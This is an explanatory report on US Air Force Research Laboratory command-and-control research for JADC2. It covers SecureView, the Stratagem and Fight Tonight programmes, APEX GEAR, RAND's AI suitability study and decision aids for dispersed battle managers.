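# Command and control research at the Air Force Research Laboratory's Information Directorate and its role in JADC2

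## The directorate, JADC2 and how research reaches the force

The Information Directorate, in Rome, New York, is the part of the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) that works on networks, cyber operations, data processing, and command and control (C2). AFRL belongs to Air Force Materiel Command, which develops and buys the service's equipment. In C2, commanders assess a situation, choose a plan, direct forces and monitor the result. Much of the directorate's recent C2 research is intended for Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), the Pentagon's effort to connect the sensors, commanders and forces of all the services. The Department of the Air Force contributes to JADC2 through its Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS).

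### How the Air Force runs an air campaign

*Defense Command and Control* (2025), from the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, describes C2 as the authority a commander exercises over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. It describes battle management as the part of C2 that directs activities during an operation. For example, choosing which targets matter most and what to send against each is C2, while telling a particular pair of fighters to turn north now is battle management.

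For an air campaign, most of this work happens in an Air Operations Center (AOC), the headquarters that plans and directs air operations across a region. MeriTalk, a government technology outlet, describes the AOC as the senior C2 element of the officer who commands the air component of a joint force. If that officer wants an enemy radar out of action before a bomber force passes, the AOC's staff turn that aim into objectives and targets. Planners then assign aircraft and weapons to each objective to produce the master air attack plan. The staff use that plan to write the air tasking order, which sets out what each air unit will fly, when and for what purpose. Once the aircraft take off, battle managers deal with problems the planners did not foresee, such as a tanker that breaks down or a radar that moves.

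Much of the work in a military operations center is clerical. Analysts read data from many systems on many screens and retype them into another system, a practice that officials call the "swivel chair". GAO traced it partly to data with different classification levels or incompatible formats. The practice is slow, and it prevents the use of AI tools because software cannot sort data that sit in separate systems.

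Large headquarters are also physically vulnerable, because an enemy who can find a building that holds a whole region's planning staff can try to destroy it or cut its communications. GAO described the same problem in the Army in August 2026, and reported that a near-term upgrade is meant to eliminate large, immobile command posts that are easy to destroy. The Air Force's answer is to spread the work over many small, mobile sites. The directorate's *Artificial Intelligence and Next Generation Distributed Command and Control* (AFRL, 2023) describes a move from "a single monolithic C2 node" to several distributed ones. Each of these sites has fewer people and less computing power, and the sites must coordinate over links that an enemy is trying to break. Much of the directorate's AI work is a response to those shortages of staff, computing power and reliable communications.

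The AOC is not about to disappear. Kessel Run, the Air Force's software factory, has begun market research on a successor that would use AI, data fusion and cloud software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kessel Run Launches Program for ‘Next-Gen’ Air Operations Center*. Development money for the AOC is also rising, from $63.1 million in fiscal 2025 to a request of $158.9 million for 2027 in the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). (The Department of War is the current name of the Department of Defense.)

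### JADC2 and ABMS in 2026

The Pentagon set out the goals of JADC2 in 2019 and created a cross-functional team to coordinate it in January 2020. In 2023 it added a C for "Combined", meaning with allies, and the name is still CJADC2. CJADC2 is a concept meant to guide what the services buy, so no programme manager runs it as one would run a new aircraft. A deputy director from the Joint Staff and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) co-chair the cross-functional team. The Army contributes through Project Convergence and the Navy through Project Overmatch.

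Officials first promoted CJADC2 as a way to connect every sensor to every shooter. A senior Air Force official told GAO that this idea is now largely viewed as unrealistic and unhelpful. In October 2024 the cross-functional team replaced the slogan with a requirements document that lists 12 functions. Several match research subjects at Rome, including generating courses of action (candidate plans put before a commander), decentralizing execution to subordinate commanders, and monitoring whether an operation is meeting its objectives.

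In February 2024 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced that the Pentagon had a "minimum viable" version of CJADC2 (Demarest, 2024, *Pentagon achieves 'minimum viable' version of CJADC2, Hicks says*). The version grew out of the Global Information Dominance Experiments, a series that CDAO runs about every three months on operational networks with live data. US Central Command told GAO that data-sharing tools from one experiment had increased tenfold the number of targets it could identify and act on in 24 hours. That figure is the command's own, and it doesn't show whether the targets were the right ones.

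GAO's overall judgement in April 2025 was much less favourable. After more than five years, the Pentagon still had no framework to guide CJADC2 investments or measure progress. Officials at several combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in the field, could not explain how their projects fitted in. Air Force officials told the auditors that the team's strategy documents had not changed how they thought about C2. GAO also found it unclear how far, if at all, the service efforts, including ABMS, contributed to the joint goal. It recommended that the Pentagon set up a framework, share the lessons of experiments, and tackle obstacles that cut across organizations, such as over-classification. The Pentagon agreed with the other two recommendations but only partly with the first, pointing to a portfolio management process that was not yet fully in place. In July 2026 GAO still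 listed all three as open.

ABMS has a clearer owner, the Air Force's Program Executive Office for Command, Control, Communications and Battle Management (C3BM), which leads it as part of a wider architecture called the DAF Battle Network. By September 2025 C3BM had led that network for three years, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center. In June 2026 the contractor SAIC won a place on a contract worth up to $192 million to develop the underlying infrastructure, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Beyond Aircraft & Missiles*.

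The ABMS budget has grown quickly, though not as fast as the Air Force wanted. According to the Department of War, ABMS received $595.5 million in fiscal 2025 and $870.9 million in 2026, and the request for 2027 is $1,040.9 million. The Air Force had requested almost the same amount for 2026, $1,040.5 million, according to the contract database HigherGov, but Congress enacted about $170 million less.

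### The directorate's mission and the idea of complexity

AFRL divides the directorate's work into four areas: communications networks, cyber operations, the processing of intelligence data, and "Autonomy, Command & Control and Decision Support". In a summary dated October 2024, the stated vision for the last area is "mastering and imposing complexity". The phrase goes back to the directorate's research on "multi-domain command and control", the Air Force's earlier term for much of what became JADC2.

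The fullest statement is AFRL's *Mastering Complexity in Multi Domain Command & Control (MDC2)* (2017), a request to industry for information with no contract money attached. The directorate argued there that any C2 system has to do three things at once. It must reduce uncertainty in spite of the enemy, work faster than the enemy's own decision cycle, and do both without extra people. It wrote this as

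C2 = f(uncertainty, tempo, manpower)

for a given operating domain, such as air or space. The function f has no stated form, so nobody can compute anything with it. Its use is to show where complexity enters, since the complexity of a domain drives all three variables. The directorate also held that complexity multiplies when an operation spans several domains. An invented example shows why that matters: with ten options each in air, space and cyberspace, planners who treat the domains separately have 30 options to consider, while those who combine them have 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000. From this the directorate concluded that the work would outgrow human capacity and that machine reasoning would have to take on part of it.

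The second half of the argument is that if complexity slows a headquarters down, an attack that arrives through several domains at once, in an order that keeps changing, should slow the enemy's headquarters and overload its decisions. The directorate called such combinations "effects chains". It also recognized that a C2 system complex enough to run these attacks might slow down its own users first. Its test of success was therefore whether the friendly C2 system stayed less complex than the effects it produced.

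No one could apply that sensible rule in 2017. The directorate acknowledged that it would first have to establish measures of C2 complexity, and it listed measuring the complexity imposed on an enemy among the unsolved problems. The request also covered more practical subjects, including C2 services that users can recombine as needed, automated generation of courses of action, and planning that keeps working despite losses and poor communications. Respondents had to rate the maturity of their technology and estimate the time and money needed to reach a working prototype.

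The request has ended, but "C2 complexity dominance" is now a subject in the directorate's main AI call. The contact for that subject is Nathaniel Gemelli, who was one of the two technical contacts in 2017.

### From a call for research to a programme

AFRL does not equip operational units, so its work usually passes through several organizations before reaching them. The directorate publishes a broad agency announcement (BAA), an open call for research proposals in stated technical areas. A company or university wins an award and builds a prototype. Military users try the prototype in an exercise or experiment, and if it does well, a programme office such as C3BM can adopt it, pay to finish it and keep it running. Good research can stall at any of these stages, most easily at the last, because a different organization has to fund it.

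The directorate's 2023 call, *Artificial Intelligence and Next Generation Distributed Command and Control*, shows how the first steps work. It opened on 31 August 2023 and closes on 30 August 2028. Applicants first send a three-page white paper, and only those the directorate invites may submit a full proposal. AFRL estimated total funding at about $99 million but reserved the right to make no awards. It expected most awards to be between $200,000 and $20 million, and none to run normally longer than 48 months. Spread evenly over fiscal years 2024 to 2028, the estimated total is just under $20 million a year, roughly a fiftieth of the 2027 request for ABMS.

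Besides ordinary contracts and grants, the terms allow the directorate to use "other transactions", which are flexible agreements outside the normal procurement rules. If a contractor successfully completes a prototype under one of these agreements, the government may then award a production contract. This makes it legally easier for a programme office to adopt the work, but does not require the office to buy it.

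The call began with eight technical areas, which DefenseScoop's *Air Force releases BAA on artificial intelligence for next-gen command and control* listed when the call launched. The directorate has since amended the call at least a dozen times. According to the amendment notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Next Generation Distributed Command and Control*, Amendment 10 added a ninth area, and Amendment 11 added a tenth and closed the third to new white papers. The third area on the original list was advanced wargaming agents, which Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Air Force eyes artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* still included among ten areas in December 2025.

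That left nine areas as of Amendment 12:

- the command and control of AI systems themselves
- a toolbox of AI components built to common standards
- interactive learning, for problems that need a user's intuition
- C2 complexity dominance
- generative AI
- software-defined distributed C2
- tactical AI for detecting and locating signals
- mission planning for uncrewed aircraft that must take new tasks when teammates are lost
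- AI decision support for dispersed battle managers

IC News' *AFRL posted AI and next-gen distributed C2 BAA* reported that the directorate issued another update on 1 July 2026. White papers for fiscal 2028 are due by 15 March 2027, and the value remains $99 million, according to *DAF Issues Broad Agency Announcement on AI Application in Next-Generation C2* (Bennet, 2026).

GAO found that organizations running C2 experiments often recorded what they learned but did not share it widely. It warned that others might then spend time on problems already solved or develop tools already fielded. A prototype from Rome can therefore do well in an exercise with one group of users and remain unknown to others.

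### SecureView, from laboratory product to ABMS device

The directorate's clearest documented contribution to ABMS is SecureView, a non-AI system that lets a person use several classified networks from one computer. The military keeps networks of different classification apart, so reading three of them has traditionally required three computers. SecureView instead runs separate virtual machines, which are simulated computers isolated from one another, on a single workstation. Administrators can create a new one when a user needs another network. Programme manager Eileen Goodell said in an AFRL release (2022) that some sites have more than 30 security domains on one workstation.

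Agencies began using SecureView in 2011, and the directorate runs its programme office from Rome. By August 2022 SecureView had more than 16,000 users across the federal government, twice as many as in 2017. The government owns the technology, so the military and the intelligence agencies do not depend on one vendor, an advantage that AFRL (2021) stressed in a fact sheet. Officials from several organizations told GAO they feared this kind of dependence on a single company's AI software in the CJADC2 experiments.

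SecureView was about nine years old when it became part of ABMS. In 2020 the Air Force was assembling ABMS from a set of products with matching names, including cloudONE for storing data and deviceONE for accessing it. Breaking Defense (2020) reported in May that AFRL built deviceONE from commercial laptops costing around $2,000 each, loaded with SecureView and connected through networking equipment that follows National Security Agency (NSA) standards. By September, AFRL (2020) was calling the product ABMS DeviceOne SecureView in a fact sheet that described it as a way to work on classified networks from home or on the road.

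AFRL's *Secure, Cost Effective Access to Multiple Independent Levels of Security* describes the device's three elements. SecureView runs on the laptop and keeps the classification levels apart. Classified traffic travels through a protected tunnel over commercial communications, under an NSA scheme called Commercial Solutions for Classified. At the far end, a data center on SIPRNet, the military's secret-level network, supplies the user's desktop, applications and storage. Secret files stay in the data center, and the laptop stores only unclassified data. Preston Dunlap, then the Air Force's chief architect, told Breaking Defense that one could "literally, throw it on the street", though he did not recommend it.

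The device suited ABMS because people in a dispersed headquarters need to reach secret data from wherever they are, and it required little change to existing networks. It is less clear how many people used it for that purpose, since the figure of 16,000 users is for SecureView across the whole government, not the ABMS version.

SecureView also solves only part of the swivel-chair problem. It replaces several machines with one, but it doesn't move information between networks. The directorate makes a separate tool for that, XARBITOR. AFCEA's *A TITAN Set of Solutions* describes the suite that includes both products. Transfers also require approval from someone with the authority to give it. GAO found that the military departments can set classification levels but can't use that authority to arrange transfers between levels. Officials blamed this gap for some of the longest data-sharing delays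 in CJADC2.

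## AI tools for planning air operations

Military planners were using AI software decades before JADC2. During the Gulf War of 1991, US Transportation Command, which moves American forces worldwide, planned its shipments with a program called the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool. *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, a RAND Corporation study by Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021), credited the program with getting tanks and heavy artillery to Saudi Arabia three weeks sooner than would otherwise have been possible. The study traced the program to AI research supported by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and did not mention a contribution from the laboratory at Rome. It also noted that few AI systems had made the same move from research into military use.

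### Stratagem

By 2019 AI systems had reached superhuman play in chess, Go and poker. That October the directorate opened a broad agency announcement, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Stratagem* (2019), to find out whether the methods behind those systems could help people run an air battle. Estimated funding was about $9.9 million. Researchers would first develop AI that could devise strategies in complex games. They would also record military experts playing video games based on Air Force problems, so that the software could learn from them. Finally, they would transfer the resulting strategies to more realistic simulations, such as the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling (AFSIM).

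The directorate set the goal of "matching and then exceeding expert human gameplay in advanced wargames." These games would use maps 50 to 500 miles on a side and last up to 100 turns of one day each, with squadrons, ships, and brigades or battalions as the units. AI agents would play alongside human planners or against them, and would play large batches of games on their own to produce candidate plans. The directorate would judge each plan by how many objectives it achieved with the forces available.

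Combat in the game would follow simple rules of probability. If two units differed only in size, for example, the larger one would probably suffer less damage. An agent that learns to win by exploiting these rules may do badly in a simulation with better physics or a cleverer opponent, so the transfer to AFSIM would have been the real test. However, the directorate initially invited white papers only on developing strategies. It told applicants to wait for dates on the other subjects, and the notes on the call's seven amendments list none.

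### The design of Fight Tonight

In December 2021 the directorate moved from games to a real planning task. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Fight Tonight* (2021) called for combining AI with interactive gaming to shorten air operations planning, especially the writing of the master air attack plan. The call had about $99 million in estimated funding, ten times as much as Stratagem.

Air operations planning is still mostly manual. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes a 72-hour cycle from the commander's guidance to the first flights. The best weapon, aircraft, crew, escorts and tankers often aren't available for every target, so planners have to rework the assignments. Lt. Col. Sean Carlson, the Fight Tonight programme manager, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that planners must commit to one course of action early (*AFRL's 'Fight Tonight' to Prototype AI and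 Gaming Tech for Attack Planning*). By the time they finish, the situation may have changed so much that the plan no longer works well. During Operation Desert Storm in 1991, 20 to 40 percent of flights changed between conception and execution, according to Walsh and colleagues.

Under Fight Tonight, planners would connect AI software to the data sources they already use in an AOC, which cover targets, aircraft, weapons, fuel and airspace. The AI would then generate many candidate plans. Jeffrey Hudack, the programme's technical director, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI is good at the parts of the problem with known quantities, such as how much fuel a mission needs or which weapon suits a target.

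People would then adjust the candidate plans, the step covered by the call's first technical area, Interactive Plan Refinement. They would account for factors that a machine cannot read from the data, including political considerations. Suppose a planner delays one strike by two hours to avoid a diplomatic visit. The tanker supporting that strike must then fly later, so another mission loses its fuel and needs a different tanker. Working through such a chain of changes by hand takes many hours, and Hudack said Fight Tonight would reduce this to minutes.

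In the second technical area, Plan Gaming and Outcome Analysis, software would test plans by simulating the friendly ("blue") strategy against an enemy ("red") strategy, faster than real time and under many conditions. A planner could add bad weather, a loss of communications or an unexpected enemy tactic to see which plans still succeed. According to Raytheon Technologies' *Raytheon Intelligence & Space to Gamify Master Air Attack Planning for USAF* (2022), these simulations would also reveal possibilities that nobody had considered.

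The commander would receive a comparison of options, with those most likely to meet the objectives highlighted and the details available underneath. Carlson expected the number of options to rise from two or three to hundreds. The programme needs a gaming interface because nobody can compare that many air campaigns in a spreadsheet.

The directorate aimed to cut the time needed to produce a master air attack plan from 36 hours or more to four. Raytheon advertised planning "9x faster than current methods", which is the same target expressed as a ratio (36 ÷ 4). Both figures date from before the contractor had built the system, so neither is a measured result.

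The speed-up ratio also depends on how long planning takes now. Walsh and colleagues found that two shifts of planners take 24 hours to produce the plan, so cutting that to four hours would be a sixfold gain. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco put allocation and scheduling at 12 to 18 hours. These figures probably cover different portions of the job, so a measured speed-up will be hard to interpret unless the testers state which tasks they timed. Even full success would save at most 32 of the cycle's 72 hours if nothing else changed, because selecting targets and writing orders also take time.

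### BAE Systems and APEX GEAR

The directorate planned two awards in each technical area. BAE Systems won $17 million for plan gaming, according to Shephard Media's *BAE Systems harnesses artificial intelligence for air operations planning*. BAE's research unit, FAST Labs, worked with Uncharted Software and the Kestrel Institute on an interface in which planners drag and drop parts of a plan and explore plausible futures. The company promised that a series of small adjustments would take minutes instead of hours. It is unclear what became of the prototype.

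The better-documented prototype is APEX GEAR, from RTX BBN Technologies in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The name stands for Air Plan Environment for Execution, Gaming, Exploration, Assessment, and Refinement. BBN won the contract in August 2022 in a competition that drew 12 offers, according to HigherGov's *FA875022C1532*. The contract's potential value later grew from $24.9 million to $38.0 million, and its end date moved from February to December 2025.

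In July 2025 AFRL awarded BBN a $33.7 million follow-on contract that runs to 22 October 2027. The award notice, reproduced in EnvZone's *$33.7M Contract to RTX BBN Supports Cutting-Edge Scenario Planning for Air Operations* (2025), lists only one offer. It describes an integrated prototype that BBN will link to external systems for full-scale scenarios. This closely matches the wording of Fight Tonight's planned second phase, in which the tool would have to plan for thousands of targets as part of a coalition force in a major Air Force evaluation. On the original timetable of 30 months followed by 24, the second phase would have ended in February 2027, so the work is running about eight months late.

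AFRL has described APEX GEAR as a success without publishing much to support this. *AFRL picks up the pace of combat planning* (Montalbano, 2025) reported that the prototype was already shortening decision times and producing more thorough plans. *APEX GEAR* (Law, 2025), a video made for AFRL, describes a system that delivers several attack plan options "in minutes". Neither the report nor the video's description gives a test design, a number of planners or a comparison with the existing process. The claim about minutes also covers only the time the software takes to produce options, while the four-hour target is for a finished plan, which people have to check, change and approve.

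Neither AFRL nor BBN appears to have published measured results, and there is no public sign yet that an AOC has installed the tool. The original schedule put installation in the second phase, so it could still happen before October 2027.

APEX GEAR would join more than 50 commercial and government products that the AOC already relies on, many with proprietary interfaces that change often. Walsh and colleagues cited the difficulty of integrating these products as one reason the Air Force cancelled an earlier upgrade, AOC 10.2. Its replacement includes KRADOS, a cloud-based suite from Kessel Run. By the time Fight Tonight opened, the AOC at Al Udeid in Qatar was using KRADOS to plan and execute the master air attack plan, according to Defense Daily's *AFRL Seeks Significant Reduction in Air Tasking Order Planning Time*. The Air Force might also adopt APEX GEAR through its planned next-generation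 AOC, although by May it had issued only a request for information and two sets of questions and answers for that system, according to Defense One's *Air Force wants AI in its air-ops command-and-control system* (2026).

### RAND's study of AI for command and control

Without test results, the best public evidence on this kind of tool comes from the RAND study. The directorate commissioned it in 2019 to find out where AI could help Air Force C2. Nathaniel Gemelli, the first technical contact for Stratagem, was one of AFRL's two action officers for the study.

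Walsh and colleagues began with ten characteristics that make a C2 problem hard:

- the pace of operations
- how quickly the environment changes
- the complexity of the problem
- how far planners can split it into simpler parts
- the data available for training and testing
- noise in those data
- the unpredictability of an action's results
- how clearly anyone has defined the goals
- missing information about the situation and the enemy
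- the stakes

They rated ten C2 processes and ten games on ten characteristics, from 0 (absent) to 4 (present to a large extent). The median game had 2.5 of the characteristics, and the median C2 process had nine. In chess, for example, both players see the whole board and the rules never change, but a planner in an AOC has neither advantage. This difference is a serious problem for the idea behind Stratagem, because an AI system can become superhuman at a game without facing most of what makes C2 difficult.

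The researchers then defined eight capabilities of AI systems. Three concern the quality of the answers and the computing resources needed to produce them: computational efficiency, soundness (returning only valid solutions) and optimality (returning the best one). Data efficiency and learning concern how a system improves with training. Robustness is the ability to give reasonable answers in unexpected conditions. An expert can understand why an explainable system produced an answer and can establish that an assured system works as intended.

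To connect the two lists, RAND invited 50 AI researchers to join an online panel. The panel rated each capability's importance for each characteristic from 1 to 9, discussed the results, and then rated the pairs again. It rated 36 of the 80 pairs extremely important. Robustness was extremely important for nine of the ten characteristics and assurance for seven. All four learning systems that RAND rated, including the game-playing program AlphaZero, scored zero on assurance.

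RAND combined these ratings into a suitability score:

suitability = Σ pᵢ × sⱼ

Here pᵢ is the problem's rating on characteristic i, sⱼ is the system's rating on capability j, and the sum covers only the 36 critical pairs. A capability therefore adds to a system's score only when the problem requires it.

The score is a rough guide. In chess, AlphaZero scores 33 points and alpha-beta pruning, an older search method, scores 85, although AlphaZero is the stronger player. RAND defended this by arguing that the older method is easier to explain and verify, which matters in real operations. That is a reasonable priority, but it means a high score does not predict good performance. The ratings date from around 2020, and none of the ten systems was a large language model.

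Three case studies extended the analysis. One trained an agent in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II to position an airborne sensor that became less accurate with distance. Another used game theory to help people plan the recovery of isolated personnel. The third, on the master air attack plan, is the most useful for judging APEX GEAR.

### The master air attack plan case

Walsh and colleagues built a small version of the planning problem with 20 aircraft of five types, four tankers and eight bases. The software received a list of 50 partly planned missions, each of which needed between one and seven aircraft, and had 24 hours to fit them into. It had to choose which missions to fly, when to fly them, which aircraft to send and where each group would refuel. The quality of a plan was the total value of the missions it included:

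maximize Σ vₘxₘ

In this formula vₘ is the value of mission m, and xₘ is 1 if the plan includes the mission and 0 if not. The constraints required, for instance, that every aircraft have enough fuel to return to base and enough time on the ground before flying again.

RAND compared two ways of solving the problem. A greedy heuristic takes the missions in order of importance and schedules each one if it can. A mixed-integer program describes the whole problem as a set of equations, some with whole-number variables, and a commercial solver searches for the best plan. The solver will find that plan if it has enough time and computing power, but the heuristic might not. RAND ran both on 100 small problems of ten missions each and then on the full set of 50 missions.

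| Result | Mixed-integer program | Greedy heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| Small problems solved optimally | 100% | 46% |
| Full problem: shortfall from the best possible value | within 2% after ten hours | within 17% after two seconds |
| Full problem: missions scheduled | 32 | 31 |
| Full problem: missions refuelled per tanker flight | 7.5 | 2.6 |

The two plans contained almost the same number of missions, but the solver's plan had a higher total value and used the tankers far better. The solver aligned the start times of missions in the same area so that one tanker could serve several of them. The heuristic ignores the resources each mission needs, so it can assign many aircraft to a mission that is only slightly more important than the next.

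Most of the solver's ten hours brought little benefit, since it overtook the heuristic after about ten minutes and spent the rest closing the last 15 percentage points. When communications are poor, it helps if all the aircraft in a group come from the same base, so the researchers added a penalty for mixing bases. This cut the average number of bases per mission from 1.9 to 1.4 without reducing the plan's total value.

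The heuristic won on the suitability score, 199 to 176. It gained 24 points for speed and 8 for being easier to explain, and lost 9 on optimality. RAND then proposed a hybrid, in which the solver starts from the heuristic's plan and improves it for as long as time allows. The hybrid scored 200, but a one-point lead is too small to matter on a scale built from expert opinion. The measured times are a good reason to prefer the hybrid, because planners would have a usable plan within seconds and probably a much better one within minutes.

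### Implications for APEX GEAR

Even the slower method would have easily met a four-hour limit on RAND's problem. Fight Tonight's second phase is much harder because it involves thousands of targets, compared with RAND's 50 missions. Walsh and colleagues warned that solving times could become prohibitive with vastly more targets. A tool that must produce hundreds of plans and revise them whenever a planner makes a change will almost certainly need fast approximate methods for at least part of the work. Its plans may then fall some way short of the best available, and measuring the gap would require a slower solver for comparison.

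RAND also suggested organizing the options by risk rather than simply producing more of them. Each mission would have a risk as well as a value. The solver would find the most valuable plan whose total risk stays below a limit, then raise the limit slightly and solve again. Repeating this would give a curve of plans, each the best available at its level of risk. A commander could choose from a dozen such plans more easily than from hundreds with no clear order.

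RAND's case differs most from a real campaign in its treatment of the enemy. In RAND's main test, no aircraft is shot down, every tanker is available all day and refuelling takes no time. The solver's plan was nearly optimal only under those assumptions. APEX GEAR would account for the enemy by playing each plan against a simulated opponent, so its advice can only be as good as the simulation. Walsh and colleagues found that models of adversary behaviour are less mature than models of physics. They also noted that even where a suitable simulator exists, as AFSIM does for parts of air attack planning, trying every possibility can take too much computing.

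Generating more options can make this problem worse. Suppose the simulator gives an enemy missile a range of 20 miles when its true range is 30. Routes that pass 25 miles from the launcher will look both safe and short, so plans that use them will rank highly. A team that writes three plans by hand might avoid those routes by luck or from experience. Software that searches hundreds of plans for the highest score is much more likely to recommend one that depends on the error. Testing the leading plans in a second, independently built simulator would catch some of these mistakes.

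Human review is the other safeguard, and it takes time. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that in a separate Air Force experiment, AI wrote attack plans hundreds of times faster than people but got some of them wrong. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that people tend to trust computer-generated answers too much, and that faster software may lead commanders to underestimate how much time and staff their judgements still need. If the four hours leave no room for checking, some of the time saved will come from skipping human review.

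For these reasons, planning time alone is not enough to show that APEX GEAR works. In 2021 RAND gave the directorate a sample scorecard for this task. Besides speed, it lists the percentage of invalid assignments, the comparison with the best known plan, the percentage of targets destroyed and users' ratings. Testing teams on the same scenario with and without the tool, and reporting these measures for both, would answer most of the open questions.

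Software that scored well in such a test would still have to get the data it needs. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider scheduling software the easier part, since delivery companies already solve similar problems, although not under attack. Those companies know where all their vehicles and parcels are, but the Air Force keeps much of the equivalent information in the files of individual squadrons. In one of their examples, a target requires four cruise missiles, and a squadron has two pilots and two F-35s, each able to carry two of the missiles. Unless the software has access to the pilots' qualifications, it cannot determine whether they are allowed to use that missile, and someone has to contact the squadron and ask.

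## Decision aids for dispersed battle management and how they performed in tests

Even a good attack plan needs changing after takeoff, and the Air Force expects battle managers to make many of those changes from small, scattered posts. This expectation follows from Agile Combat Employment, the service's concept of spreading aircraft and crews over many bases. The directorate has proposed several tools for these battle managers. AFRL does not appear to have published test results for these tools, but the Air Force has tested similar ones from other developers since April 2025.

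### Planning from many small posts

In a single headquarters, a planner can check whether a colleague has already taken a tanker. If two posts share the planning and the link between them fails, both may assign the same tanker to different missions, and nobody will notice until two groups of fighters arrive short of fuel. Each post also needs to know what it may decide alone. A commander can settle this in advance, for example by allowing a post to divert aircraft to a new target if it has heard nothing from headquarters for 30 minutes.

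The directorate sought to support this kind of delegation through AFRL's *Coordinating Austere Nodes through Virtualization and Analysis of Streams (CANVAS)* (2024), a call for research with about $24.9 million in estimated funding. CANVAS treats damaged and contested communications as the normal condition. Its first part is a "virtual C2 layer" in which a command post would simulate a change to its rules or delegated authorities before sending it out. The second part is a framework for carrying out the resulting tasks at many separate posts. For fiscal 2025 and 2026, the directorate accepted proposals only for certain components of the virtual layer, so work on the second part had to wait.

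Ryan Hilliard, who manages CANVAS, is also the contact for software-defined distributed C2 in the directorate's 2023 AI call, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Air Force eyes artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning for command*. "Software-defined" here means that software, rather than the layout of a building, determines which post does which work. AI would coordinate missions across the posts and balance surviving losses, using scarce resources well and finishing on time (Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AFRL broadens AI research to integrate electronic warfare, cyber, and kinetic battle*). These aims conflict. For example, if two posts prepare the same refuelling plan, it will survive the loss of either post but take twice the staff time.

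### Aircraft and posts that lose contact

Uncrewed aircraft have a similar problem. Under the 2023 call, the directorate wants an Autonomous Aerial Mission Manager (A2M2) that would run on the aircraft. If a team lost contact with headquarters or one of its members, the remaining aircraft would message each other directly and reassign the missions. For example, if an enemy shot down the aircraft jamming a radar, the others could compare their fuel, position and equipment, and the best suited could take over the jamming.

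This works only if the aircraft agree on which of them are left. If jamming split a team of six into two groups of three, each group might treat the other as lost and take over its missions. Commanders would also have to decide which missions the aircraft may reassign without approval, since taking over a surveillance patrol is a much smaller step than taking over a strike.

Better communications would make such cases rarer. RTX BBN Technologies, the developer of APEX GEAR, has demonstrated PACE4ACE, a system that switches automatically among satellite links, tactical radios and other channels. PACE stands for "Primary, Alternate, Contingency and Emergency", the order in which military users fall back from one means of communication to the next. In the demonstration, four dispersed sites stayed connected when their high-capacity links were jammed, according to the company announcement carried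 by ASDNews. The announcement includes no figures for switching time or the amount of data that got through. The amount matters because a low-power radio carries far less than a satellite link, so a post could stay connected and still be unable to send a full plan.

AFRL and the US Army Aviation and Missile Command funded PACE4ACE. The announcement does not name a directorate, but the contract number begins with FA8750, which *Artificial Intelligence and Next Generation Distributed Command and Control* gives as the code for AFRL's contracting office in Rome. The Information Directorate was therefore probably involved, although the code identifies only the office that handled the contract, not the part of AFRL that paid for it.

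### Air RAID and the number of possible pairings

Air RAID is the directorate's proposed assistant for battle managers. It appears to belong to the call's tenth technical area, which covers decision support for dispersed forces. It is meant for long-range "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it and checking the result. It would take in the state of the battle, including thousands of friendly assets, threats and targets, and the constraints on each mission. From these it would continuously rank the threats and recommend which weapon to use against which target.

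People cannot do this unaided at such a scale because the number of possible plans grows much faster than the number of aircraft. Suppose that a battle manager has ten aircraft and ten tasks, and each aircraft takes one task. The first aircraft can take any of the ten tasks, the second any of the remaining nine, and so on. The number of possible pairings is

10! = 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800

There are about 3.6 million ways to assign 10 aircraft to 10 tasks, one each. Checking one assignment per second without a break would take six weeks. With 20 aircraft and 20 tasks, there are about 2.4 billion billion possible assignments.

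People cope by using shortcuts, such as sending the best aircraft to the most important task, but these can fail even with two aircraft. Suppose a stealth fighter is worth 10 points on the first task and 9 on the second, while an older jet is worth 8 and 1. Sending the stealth fighter to the first task and the older jet to the second gives 11 points (10 + 1). Swapping the two aircraft gives 17 (9 + 8).

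If the value of each pairing is independent of the others, standard algorithms can quickly find the best combination without checking every one, even for thousands of aircraft. In a real battle, the values often depend on one another. For example, a strike may be possible only if another aircraft first jams a radar. Air RAID and APEX GEAR would then probably need fast approximate methods.

The battle manager would still make the decision, but that can mean much or little involvement. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Col. John Ohlund, who directs the ABMS Cross-Functional Team, distinguished a person who helps work out the options from one who makes final choices after a computer has ranked and sequenced everything. His team is an Air Force and Space Force group separate from the joint team that coordinates CJADC2. By his definition, Air RAID would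 put people in the second position, "on the loop". They could reject a recommendation, but they might never see a good option that the software had ranked too low.

### Planning physical and non-physical attacks together

In mid-2026 the directorate added Technical Area 11 to the call. It covers planning for electronic warfare, cyber operations, information operations and physical ("kinetic") attacks in a single system. Specialists in these fields often plan separately, which can waste resources or cause conflicts. To get bombers past an enemy radar, for instance, one team might plan to jam it, another to disable its network and a third to bomb it, when one would be enough. The jamming might also drown out a signal that intelligence officers were using to track the radar's operators.

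According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, AFRL will judge proposed systems on planning speed, how well they allocate resources across different kinds of operations, and whether their courses of action are better than those that specialists produce separately. The last test is the most informative, because it compares the software with the existing process. It will be fair only if the specialists are competent in their own fields and have enough time to plan properly.

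A combined plan also needs approval from more than one authority. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint to ensure mission*, Ohlund pointed out that an Air Force battle manager has no authority to carry out a space or cyber attack. The battle manager can only prepare options for a commander who has that authority. If that commander is at another post and the link is down, the plan may have to wait, even if it took only seconds to write.

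### The Transformational Model and the DASH experiments

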